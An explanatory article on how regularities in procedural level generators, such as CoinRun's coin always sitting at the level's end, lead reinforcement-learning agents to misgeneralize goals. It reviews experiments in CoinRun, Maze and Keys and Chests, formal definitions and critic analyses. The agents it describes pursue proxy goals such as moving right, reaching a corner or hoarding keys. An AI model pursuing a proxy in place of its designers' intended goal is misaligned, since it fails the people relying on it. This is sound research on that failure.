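# Level generator artifacts that create spurious cues for the rewarded goal

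## How generated levels teach an agent its goal

CoinRun is a video game that researchers use to train AI programs. A character starts at the left of a level, dodges saws and monsters, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin after training, and their programs generally ran past it to the end of the level.

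A program called the level generator made the levels, and one of its rules puts the coin at the end of every level. Level generator artifacts are regularities like this one, which come from how the levels are made and which nobody intended as part of the task. They predict the reward well enough that an agent can learn to pursue them instead of the goal.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner, called the agent, acts in an environment, here a game, that advances in timesteps. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that is usually zero. In the games discussed here, the observation is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, and the agent chooses among fifteen button combinations. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each action. In these experiments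 the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights. An episode is one attempt, from the start of a level until the agent wins, dies or runs out of time.

Training aims to raise the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, and it usually counts later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

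*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun and set the discount factor γ to 0.999, because a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. With this γ, a coin with a reward of 10 is worth about 9.5 if the agent reaches it after 50 steps and about 6.1 after 500. If γ were 0.99, the coin would be worth less than 0.07 after 500 steps, and the agent would learn almost nothing from long levels.

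An untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random and occasionally gets a reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make the actions that led to the reward more probable. The CoinRun and Procgen experiments described below use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains two components together, an actor and a critic. The actor holds the policy and picks the actions. The critic estimates, from the same observation, how much return is still to come. PPO makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. A typical run repeats this process about 3,000 times, each time using about 65,000 timesteps of new play.

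The agent never receives a description of the task in this loop, only pictures and numbers. If it learns to pursue coins, it does so because coins were a reliable sign of where the reward came from in the levels it played. It could have learned to pursue any other feature of the picture that was an equally reliable sign.

### Why training moved to generated levels

For years the standard test bed for such agents was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. Each game presents nearly the same situations every time it is played, and researchers commonly tested agents on the same games and levels they had trained them on. A high score could therefore mean either that the agent had learned to play or that it had memorized a sequence of moves that works.

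Agents often memorized their training levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports results for agents in simple arcade-style games, including a version of Zelda. In that game, policies trained on a single level scored close to the maximum on it but often did worse than random button-pressing on others. Training on four hand-made levels helped only marginally.

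In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) gave agents a fixed sequence of levels. An agent that finished a level went on to the next, and an agent that failed went back to the first. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the experimenters shuffled the sequence, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

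The remedy was procedural generation: let a program make the levels, as many as anyone wants, and test the agent on levels it has never played. CoinRun was an early environment of this kind. In the 2018 paper Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on sets of different sizes and then measured how many levels each could solve. These are the results for the better of their two main network designs:

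| Levels in training set | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The gap between the two right-hand columns measures overfitting, or how much the agent's success depends on the particular levels it trained on. The gap is very large with 100 levels and nearly gone by 16,000. Repetition explains much of this. An episode lasted about 100 timesteps on average, according to *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's post on the same experiment. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps, so the agent with 100 levels played each of them roughly 25,000 times. The agent with the unlimited supply saw about two million levels only once each, so memorizing a level could not help it.

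The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2% of those levels but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 levels.

OpenAI, which produced both Cobbe papers, extended the idea from CoinRun to a suite of sixteen games, the Procgen Benchmark. To measure generalization, researchers usually train an agent on 500 levels of a game and test it on the game's full range of levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. These results date from 2018 and 2019 and used networks that are small by current standards. They matter here because they led most later researchers working with generated levels to assume that an agent that generalizes badly needs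 more levels.

### What a seed fixes

A level is one instance of a game, such as one maze. The generator produces it from a seed, a whole number that determines a sequence of pseudorandom draws, each of which sets some detail of the level. The same seed therefore always gives the same level, and a set of seeds defines a set of levels. CoinRun had 2³² possible seeds, about 4.3 billion.

The *Procgen Benchmark* documentation on PyPI lists two settings, the lowest seed and the number of levels, that together determine which levels an agent can encounter. An experimenter can therefore easily train an agent on seeds 0 to 499 and test it on the rest.

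In the Procgen games, random draws determine the layout, the positions of objects, the positions and timing of enemies, and the artwork, including the backgrounds. CoinRun's original generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal probability. The difficulty then influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear.

Cobbe and colleagues explain that Procgen's generators generally place objects by picking uniformly at random among the valid positions, "occasionally subject to game-specific constraints". Most of these constraints are harmless. In Miner, a digging game, no object may appear right next to the player. In Jumper, a platform game, obstacles may not stand side by side, since they could block the way. But a constraint also creates a regularity that holds in every level the generator produces.

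### The rules of CoinRun and Maze

Two of the sixteen games recur throughout the research on this subject.

In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left and must get past stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach the coin. Touching a saw or an enemy, or falling into a chasm, kills the character. In the Procgen version, the only reward is 10 for collecting the coin. In the 2018 paper, the level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 timesteps. The agent sees only the area around the character, so in a long level it has to travel some distance before the coin comes into view.

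According to the 2019 paper, the CoinRun generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the location of the crates, and the location and type of the obstacles. The paper does not list the coin among the things that vary. The coin is farther from the start in longer levels, but it always lies at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

In Maze, the player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right to reach the only piece of cheese. The generator picks a random size between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 and carves the maze with Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with every cell walled off and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall whose two sides are already connected, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. By default, the agent sees the whole maze. The original generator puts the cheese at a random spot, so it may be in a corner in one maze and beside the mouse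 in the next.

The difference between the original generators that matters most here is that an agent can do well in CoinRun, but not in Maze, by heading for a fixed place.

### Many levels, one coin position

Training on more levels reduces memorization because each new level breaks some of the coincidences in the old ones. A ledge that came just before the coin in one level comes just before a saw in another, so a policy that relied on the ledge starts to lose reward. But this works only for features that the generator varies. If a generator put the coin somewhere other than the end in one level out of a thousand, a training set of 100,000 levels would contain about a hundred exceptions for the agent to learn from. CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the end, so even a training set of all 4.3 billion possible levels would contain no exceptions.

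Thousands of levels can differ in layout, enemies and artwork and still share a regularity that predicts the reward, and adding more levels with the same regularity doesn't help. Langosco and colleagues normally trained on 100,000 levels, ten times the most that any Procgen game had needed to close the gap between training and test scores. The levels varied enough for their CoinRun agents to learn to jump and dodge, and the agents kept those skills when the coin was moved, but the coin's position had never varied during training.

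Testing on new levels does not expose the problem either, because the new levels come from the same generator. In the bottom row of the table, the agent solved 98.3% of levels it had never seen. An agent that heads for the coin could earn that score, but so could one that heads for the end of the level and touches the coin on arrival. Comparing training and test scores is a good way to measure whether the agent depends on particular levels, but it does not distinguish between these two goals.

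CoinRun's designers wanted to measure overfitting, and a coin at the end of every level served that purpose as well as a coin anywhere else. They could have scattered the coins, since the 2018 paper includes a second game, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins at random places in each level. Other Procgen games also have a fixed finish. In Ninja, another platform game, the rewarded mushroom is always at the end of the level, and in Climber the last platform always holds a star.

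Maze supports the same point, but there the regularity had to be added on purpose. Langosco and colleagues kept the random mazes and changed one rule of the generator, so that the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. That change was enough to produce agents that went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. More recent work makes the placement rule adjustable. In one experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), some of the training mazes have their cheese at a random position inside a square of c by c cells in the top-left corner. At c = 1 the cheese is always in the corner, and at c = 13 it can be anywhere in the maze. Changing c affects only where the cheese is placed, so an experimenter can vary that feature while keeping the rest of the generator fixed.

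## What counts as a generator artifact

The experimenters who fixed the cheese in one corner deliberately created a false cue. A definition of generator artifacts must also cover regularities that nobody created on purpose, but exclude the many that give the agent no alternative goal to pursue, such as the placement rule in Miner.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formally classifies each level by whether it distinguishes the designer's intended goal from a rival goal. If an agent could pursue the rival goal perfectly and still lose reward, training in that level can correct the agent. Otherwise, the level is useless for telling the goals apart.

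### Comparing two goals in one level

The formalism starts with a set Θ of possible levels. Each level θ fixes where the agent starts and what every action does. A separate function R assigns a numerical reward to every step the agent takes, so the same levels can go with different goals. The true goal R rewards reaching the cheese. The proxy goal R′ would reward reaching the corner, but the agent is never trained on R′, which serves only to describe what the agent might be doing instead.

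Write V(π, θ, R) for the average return that a policy π gets in level θ when R pays the rewards, and Best(R, θ) for the set of policies that get the highest possible return there. A level is non-distinguishing if

Best(R′, θ) ⊆ Best(R, θ),

which means that every best way to pursue the proxy is also a best way to pursue the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing, for some number C of at least zero, if Best(R′, θ) contains a policy π with

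V(π, θ, R) < max V(·, θ, R) − C.

Here an agent can pursue the proxy as well as possible and still fall short of the best true return by more than C.

Whether a level is distinguishing or non-distinguishing depends on which pair of goals is being compared. A maze with its cheese in the top right corner is non-distinguishing for the proxy "go to the top right corner", but usually distinguishing for the proxy "go to the bottom left corner". One generator can therefore contain several artifacts, and ruling out one proxy does not rule out the others.

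### A worked example

In one example, a mouse starts in the bottom left cell of an open 5 by 5 grid and moves one cell at a time. The true goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy would give 1 for reaching the top right corner for the first time. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward on the first move is not discounted, so cheese that takes d moves to reach is worth 0.9^(d−1).

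When the cheese is in the corner, it is 8 moves away, four up and four to the right in any order, which gives 70 shortest paths. Each is optimal for both goals and earns 0.9⁷, about 0.48. Any policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. However long the agent trains on this level, the rewards never discourage it from heading for the corner.

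Moving the cheese two cells to the left along the top row puts it 6 moves from the start and raises the best possible return to 0.9⁵, about 0.59. The corner is still 8 moves from the start, and 15 of the 70 shortest paths to it pass through the cheese. A mouse that takes one of the other 55 and then stays in the corner has pursued the proxy perfectly and earns 0. The level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.59.

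The other 15 paths show why the paper's full name for such levels is "possibly distinguishing". If play continues after the mouse eats the cheese, a mouse on one of these paths collects the full 0.59 on its way to the corner. Under the definition, some perfect corner-seeker must lose reward in the level, but the agent in training may be one that doesn't.

In the mazes the paper uses, eating the cheese ends the episode, so a mouse on one of those 15 paths would never reach the corner. A perfect corner-seeker therefore has to visit the corner first. If it then turns back, it reaches the cheese on move 10 and earns 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Under this rule, every perfect corner-seeker loses at least 0.20.

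If C is 0, every level falls into one of the two categories. With a larger C, some levels fall into neither. Suppose C is 0.55 and the cheese is one cell to the left of the corner, 7 moves from the start. The best return is 0.9⁶, about 0.53. Some corner-seekers miss the cheese, so the level isn't non-distinguishing, but none of them can lose as much as 0.55, so it isn't distinguishing either.

### Why the definition runs in one direction

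A level can be non-distinguishing even when the two goals differ, as long as an agent pursuing the proxy never loses true reward by doing so. Suppose a corridor has the mouse at one end, the corner at the other and the cheese halfway along, in a game that continues after the mouse eats. A mouse that stops at the cheese earns all of the true reward and none of the proxy reward. A mouse that runs straight to the corner also picks up the cheese, as early as any mouse could. The level is non-distinguishing because training rewards only cheese, and the corner-seeker gets it just as soon. The cheese-seeker never reaches the corner, but this doesn't affect the reward it gets in training.

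Walls can also affect whether a level is distinguishing. If they seal off the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing even when the cheese is far from the corner, because every policy earns zero reward and is therefore optimal for the true goal. If they seal off the corner but leave the cheese within reach, the level is distinguishing, because every policy is optimal for the proxy, including policies that never touch the cheese.

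Checking for all this would mean solving each maze. To measure how many distinguishing levels its training methods used, the paper checks only whether the cheese is outside the corner, which it describes as approximately correct. This slightly overstates how much corrective training an agent gets, because it counts mazes where the cheese is unreachable, and those provide none.

### From levels to generators

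A generator is a probability distribution over levels. Its distinguishing share, α, is the probability that a level it produces is C-distinguishing. The paper calls the dangerous change from one distribution to another a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. During training, a share α of levels are C-distinguishing, and after training a larger share, β, are. The worrying case is α near 0 and β near 1, because the agent almost never meets a level in which the proxy fails during training and then meets little else. In the CoinRun and Maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues, α was exactly 0 whenever the coin or the cheese never moved during training.

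As a working definition, a generator artifact is a rule of the generator that keeps α at or near zero for some proxy goal, when the designer wants the agent to cope with levels in which that proxy and the true goal differ. The formalism supplies α, but whether a constant feature is a fault depends on what the designer wants, which the formalism cannot specify.

The paper's analysis also assumes that the designer can train in distinguishing levels once someone has found them, and that the reward function gives the correct reward in those levels. The designer need not know the proxy in advance. The main definitions also assume that the agent sees the whole level, as it does in Maze. A CoinRun agent sees only its surroundings, so even a perfect coin-seeker may miss a coin that never comes into view. For such games, an appendix compares the agent only with policies that have the same limited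 view.

An artifact is a property of the level generator and exists before training, whereas goal misgeneralization is a property of a trained policy. An artifact makes goal misgeneralization possible but not certain. Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions: levels varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the true goal in training but not later. They add that these conditions are not sufficient, because the network and the learning algorithm may be biased towards the true goal anyway. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting, with a lemma that training an agent in an environment ambiguous between goals "may result in goal misgeneralisation".

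Nobody can yet predict from a generator which of the available goals an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. The formalism of levels and shares only identifies the proxies that training leaves uncorrected.

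### Artifacts and wrong reward functions

Two designers might both use the standard CoinRun generator and want the agent to get the coin. One gives the agent a reward of 10 for touching the coin, while the other mistakenly gives it for touching the wall at the end of the level. If the coin lies right against the wall and touching either one ends the episode, the two reward functions give the same reward at almost the same moment in every training level, so the two agents will probably turn out alike.

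The mistakes are nevertheless different. If the coin is halfway along a level and an agent runs past it to the end, the first designer's reward function gives 0 and the second designer's gives 10. The first designer's reward function was correct, but her generator had an artifact. According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way and scores well, whereas under goal misgeneralization it scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

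The repairs differ too. The first designer can scatter coins through her training levels, and agents that ignore them will start to lose reward. The second designer has to change her reward function. Scattering coins would make her problem worse, because the current function would then reward the agent for running past them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where the spurious cue is another agent's behaviour rather than a fixed position. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training it shares the world with a bot that visits the spheres in the right order, and it learns to follow the bot. When the experimenters swapped in a bot that visits them in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing reward, although its observations included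 the rewards it was getting. The reward function rewarded only correct visits throughout. Because the bot was always reliable in training, its path predicted reward much as the coin's position does in CoinRun.

A designer needs to distinguish the two faults to know whether to fix the reward function or the level generator. The first designer's reward function already specifies which feature of a state earns the reward, but her generator never produces a level in which that matters, so she needs to fix the generator. Both faults can still be seen as a failure to convey what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues treat CoinRun and Maze as underspecified because the training levels leave open which feature earns the reward.

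Both faults can occur together. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases. A designer who adds exceptions to a generator therefore needs to check what reward the function gives in them.

### Wrong goals and lost skills

An agent can also score badly in changed levels because it no longer plays competently. When Shah and colleagues flipped their agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, though it had no apparent goal of getting there. Low reward alone does not distinguish this case from the agent that follows the wrong bot.

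Langosco and colleagues separate them with a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). A device is described by how it reacts to each situation, and an agent by a goal that it optimizes. The same object can often be described both ways. A thermostat starts the heating when the room is cold, and it also keeps the room near a set temperature. Neither description is much simpler than the other. For a strong Go-playing network, the reactive description is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it plays to win" is short and predicts much of what the network does.

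The test turns this into a comparison of probabilities. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the system saw and did. Then

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d,

where η is the weight each goal or device has before anyone looks at the behaviour. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

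On this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. The test uses only behaviour, so a system can count as an agent without representing a goal internally.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20 by 20 grid. The possible goals were all the accessible cells, plus the true goal wherever it was. A device was a table that chose the next move based on the last move and the type of cell in front. Both kinds of system could make mistakes, and the calculation averaged over all error rates. They then scripted four kinds of behaviour. The two middle columns below are negative log probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

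| Scripted behaviour | As an agent | As a device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random moves unless the old route comes up | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Under the definition, the mouse that heads for the old place is as clearly an agent as the one that finds the new place, and only the mouse that has lost its way is a device. This is the desired result, but it is a check on the definition rather than a finding about neural networks, because the experimenters wrote all four behaviours themselves. Langosco and colleagues also say that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that useful weights over goals are hard to choose. In CoinRun they used a cruder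 rule, counting an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of skill and one that missed the coin but reached the end of the level as a case of misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues find the definition of Langosco and colleagues too broad. They add that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little further training would make it do the task well. For example, a mouse that has only ever travelled towards the top right may be unable to find its way to the bottom left. If it goes competently to the top right corner and misses the cheese, it meets the original definition. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of skill if brief retraining did not help. The gridworld test does not separate a failure of skill from a wrong goal, because it records only where the mouse goes, not where else it could have gone. The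 extra requirement seems right for anyone who wants to attribute a wrong goal to a fixed cheese position, since a fixed position can also leave an agent with too little practice at going anywhere else.

Neither definition specifies how low the reward must be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a suboptimal result need not be harmful, and they propose comparing it with what would happen if no agent were deployed. By that standard, a CoinRun agent that misses the coin does no harm, because it earns 0, the same as a level with no agent. The agent that follows the wrong bot does worse than no agent, because its total reward is well below zero. An agent acting at random would usually have ended at 0 or 1.

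### Memorized levels

The mouse in the third row of the table has memorized one route from one starting cell and moves at random when it is off that route. Langosco and colleagues expect this behaviour whenever the training environment has too little variety, so varied levels are the first of their two conditions for goal misgeneralization.

Testing on new seeds from the unchanged generator reveals memorization but not an artifact, and the two problems can hide each other. An agent that has memorized 100 levels will fail when the coin moves, but it also fails in many levels where the coin has not moved, so its failures reveal little about its goal. Training on more levels fixes the memorization but also makes the agent competent enough to run to the wrong place, so an artifact that was always in the generator may show up only with a larger training set.

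### Chance coincidences

A small training set can contain false cues that no rule of the generator produced. Suppose the cheese lies in either the left or the right half of each maze, and that each maze also has 1,000 two-valued features, such as whether some patch of wall is light or dark. A coin toss decides each feature independently. In any one maze, a given feature has an even chance of matching the side the cheese is on, say by being light when the cheese is on the left and dark when it is on the right. The chance that it matches in all of 10 mazes is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Among 1,000 features, the expected number that match every time is therefore

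1,000 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98.

On average, about one feature will predict the cheese perfectly in the training set by luck, and the probability of at least one is about 62%. An agent that learned to rely on such a feature would do well in all 10 training mazes but no better than chance in new mazes.

Adding levels quickly removes the coincidence. With 20 mazes, the expected number of perfect matches falls to about 0.001, and with 100 it is below 10⁻²⁶. An artifact remains however many levels are added, because it matches in each one with probability 1.

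Some rules fall between these cases and almost always hold. If the generator puts the cheese in the corner in 99% of levels and somewhere clearly distinguishing in the rest, α is 1%. A training set of 100 levels then has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no exceptions. For 500 levels, the usual size in Procgen experiments, the chance is 0.7%. An agent trained on a set without exceptions is in the same position as an agent whose cheese never moves, even though its generator has a distinguishing share above zero. Drawing more levels can help this agent by showing it some exceptions, but a few may not be enough to make it give up the corner, since training for the highest average return can leave a proxy in place when exceptions are rare enough.

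## Experiments with fixed coins, fixed cheese and scarce keys

By 2019, researchers had argued that an agent could keep its skills in new levels but use them to pursue the wrong goal, but nobody had demonstrated this. That September, two people on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, proposed games that could be used to look for it.

### Two proposals from 2019

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger described the general method of training an agent in an environment where several simple goals would explain the rewards equally well, then testing it where those goals would lead to different behaviour. He wanted to learn which proxies agents tend to pick up, and he expected the network might need a built-in component for solving optimization problems.

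Later that month Hubinger suggested training an agent in small mazes with a green arrow marking the exit, then testing it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The intended goal was the exit, so an agent that navigated skilfully to the arrow would have learned the wrong goal. In the later cheese experiment, by contrast, the object was the true goal and the place was the proxy.

Hubinger worried that such a demonstration could be trivial if the experimenter had built two goals to match exactly. This is a fair criticism of the cheese maze, but it applies less to CoinRun because the artifact was already in its level generator.

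Matthew Barnett proposed a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens. He suggested training the agent where keys are scarce and testing it where they are plentiful, and predicted that it would learn to collect keys for their own sake. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which were scarce when the appetite evolved.

A team that met through the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built versions of both games and added CoinRun. The post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) reported the first results, and a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues extended them. The paper replaced the post's term, "objective robustness failure", with "goal misgeneralization", which it took from Shah and colleagues.

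### One training method, three games

The team trained its agents in nearly the same way in all three games, using PPO on 100,000 levels at Procgen's hard setting for 200 million timesteps. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor of the time. The agents used an ordinary image-processing network that processed one frame at a time and had no memory of earlier frames. It didn't include the component that Hubinger had thought might be necessary.

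The agents had no practice in the changed levels before the test. The table gives the difference between training and test in each game.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin at a random reachable place | Ran to the end, often missing the coin |
| Maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese at a random place | Went to the top right corner |
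| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Langosco and colleagues changed only the test levels in CoinRun and only the training levels in Maze. They adapted Keys and Chests from Heist, another Procgen game. They report that the behaviour was consistent when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

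### CoinRun: a direction as the proxy

The CoinRun agent headed right in the test levels, but an agent seeking the coin might reasonably do the same when the coin was not yet in view, because it sees only its surroundings. The agent also ran past coins it could see, which is better evidence that it was not seeking the coin.

An agent that ignored the coin would still sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their trained agent missed the real coin less often than such an agent would miss the invisible one. The coin therefore seems to have influenced the trained agent somewhat, even though it was at the end of every training level, and it is a slight exaggeration to say that the agent ignores the coin.

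jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, and found that it behaved the same way. This makes it less likely that the result came from some peculiarity of their own training. Jacob Hilton, who had studied the published agent, replied that there was "no doubt" that the end of the level was a better description of its aim than the coin. He also noted that it had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels were less familiar to it than the team had realized.

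According to the post, agents learn to move as far right as possible because that policy is simple in terms of actions. An agent going to the coin must recognize it, locate it and choose a direction accordingly, while an agent going right mostly needs to press the same buttons and deal with obstacles as they come. The limited view probably contributes too, because the coin is off-screen for most of a long level. The agent therefore has to learn some way of moving without seeing the coin, and in the training levels moving right also works once the coin appears.

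### Maze: a place as the proxy

In Maze, the agent went to the top right corner even though it could see the cheese from the first step, so a limited view can't explain its behaviour. It still favoured the corner after being trained with the cheese placed at varying positions in a small area around that corner.

jbkjr and Langosco at first gave the same explanation as for CoinRun, that the agent had learned a simple rule about which way to move. Adam Shimi objected in a comment that getting to the top right corner of a maze is considerably more complex than always moving right. The structure of the mazes supports him. The only route to the corner may run down or left for a while, so a mouse that only ever pressed "up" and "right" would soon be stuck in a dead end. The 2022 paper classifies the corner as a location proxy and CoinRun's "move right" as a directional one.

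*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* repeated the experiment in 2025 with new code. This version put the cheese in the top left corner and gave the network a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture. When few or none of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, the agents again did badly in mazes that did.

The 2025 experiment also found that these agents would have scored highly if the reward had been for reaching the corner. An agent that was simply lost would have scored badly on this measure too. The failure therefore doesn't depend on one corner, one codebase or the details of Procgen's graphics.

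### Keys and Chests: a means as the proxy

In Keys and Chests, the agent is a mouse that picks up any key it touches but gets no reward for doing so. If it touches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent gets a reward.

The 2025 version of the game used 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests at test. In both cases the agent can open at most three chests. In training, each key lets it open one more chest, and chests are easy to find because there are so many. At test, the first three keys are just as useful, but the other seven are useless. An agent that still treats every key as valuable spends time collecting the extra keys instead of opening chests.

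Although the reward function doesn't reward collecting keys, PPO can still teach an agent to collect them. Once the critic has learned that an agent with a key usually gets a reward soon, its value estimate rises whenever the agent picks one up, so PPO reinforces the moves that led to the key. The agent can't open more chests than it has collected keys, so it picks up keys at least as often as it opens chests, and it does so earlier. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this made the proxy easier to learn.

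At test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons of the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right of the screen.

This agent's goal is less clear than those of the agents in the other two games. The team described it as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". Shimi suggested that it might instead collect all the keys and then open all the chests. If he is right, the agent eventually gets every reward and loses only through delay. With the team's discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 100 steps reduces a chest's value by about 10%. If the agent runs out of time before reaching the chest, it loses the whole reward.

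The agent's average reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, which suggests that it lost more than a little time. But that comparison is fair only if the agent can open equally many chests in both kinds of level, as it can when there are 3 of one item and 10 of the other. Barnett had proposed a more direct check, comparing the trained agent with one hand-written program that collects keys as well as possible and another that opens chests as well as possible, but the published results don't include it. The 2025 version reproduced the basic failure with agents that could see the whole maze.

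In this game, the artifact is the ratio of keys to chests. Someone looking at a few training levels would find nothing odd about where the keys and chests are. To notice the artifact, they would have to ask whether the agent will ever encounter a level with more keys than it needs.

### What the CoinRun critic had learned

Running past the coin shows that the agent's goal is not simply the coin. It doesn't show whether the agent is trying to move right or reach the wall at the end, because moving right leads to the wall in every training level. The team ran two more experiments to distinguish these possibilities, and also examined the critic.

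The actor and the critic share most of one network but have separate output layers. The actor does not directly use the critic's estimate to choose an action, so its choices can be inconsistent with that estimate.

jbkjr and Langosco began by following the critic's estimate through a single test episode. It rose sharply as the character approached the far wall, while any reaction to the coin was much weaker and uncertain. One episode is thin evidence, so the 2022 paper used 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and at no stage did the coin make a significant difference.

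In training levels, even an accurate critic would give a high estimate near the end, because the character has survived most of the obstacles and is a few steps from a reward. But this critic wrongly gives an equally high estimate when there is no coin. It also did not raise its estimate when a coin appeared halfway through a level, as a critic that had learned to rely on the coin would have.

Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. They caution that these maps are hard to read and that the coin may still have had some effect.

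For the second experiment, the team changed the game so the character could pass through the end wall. If the actor had been heading for the place where the critic's estimate was highest, the character should have stopped at the wall or come back to it after going through. Instead, the character reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. In the episode the paper plots, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, just before the character went through the wall.

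The actor's behaviour fits one proxy, "move right", and the critic's estimates fit another, "be at the wall". Both proxies worked in training. The critic had to predict reward from the picture, where the wall was a reliable sign that a reward was close, and "right" was nearly always a good button for the actor to choose. The coin was next to the wall and touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never had to decide what to do beyond the wall during training. PPO compares the actor and critic only in situations that the agent meets, so it would not have corrected a disagreement about what lies past the wall.

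A critic predicts reward, so its mistaken prediction of reward at the wall does not mean that it wants to be there. Anyone who tried to infer the agent's goal from the situations the critic rates highest would have got the wrong answer. Langosco and colleagues add that the actor might pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

### Do these agents have goals or habits?

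A sceptic could argue from the passable-wall result that "goal" is the wrong word. The character keeps moving right after it has passed the end of the level, which looks like a habit. It could have learned "hold right, and jump when something is in the way" without its network representing a destination.

The researchers concede much of this. jbkjr and Langosco call what they observed a "behavioral objective", the goal an agent appears to pursue when we describe it as having intentions. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for good ways to reach an objective. They tried their formal test for telling agents from devices only on scripted paths, so it hasn't ruled out that the CoinRun agent is following a habit.

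CoinRun and Maze agents cope with layouts they have never seen, so they can't have merely memorized a fixed list of moves. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that couldn't cope with changes to its layout. It was trained in a small grid where the target was always in the top right corner and a patch of lava was always in the same place, and it got stuck when either was moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but the agent lost the ability to get around at all, so its behaviour gives no sign of a goal.

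In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a Maze network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that area and the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In others, the network took it towards the corner.

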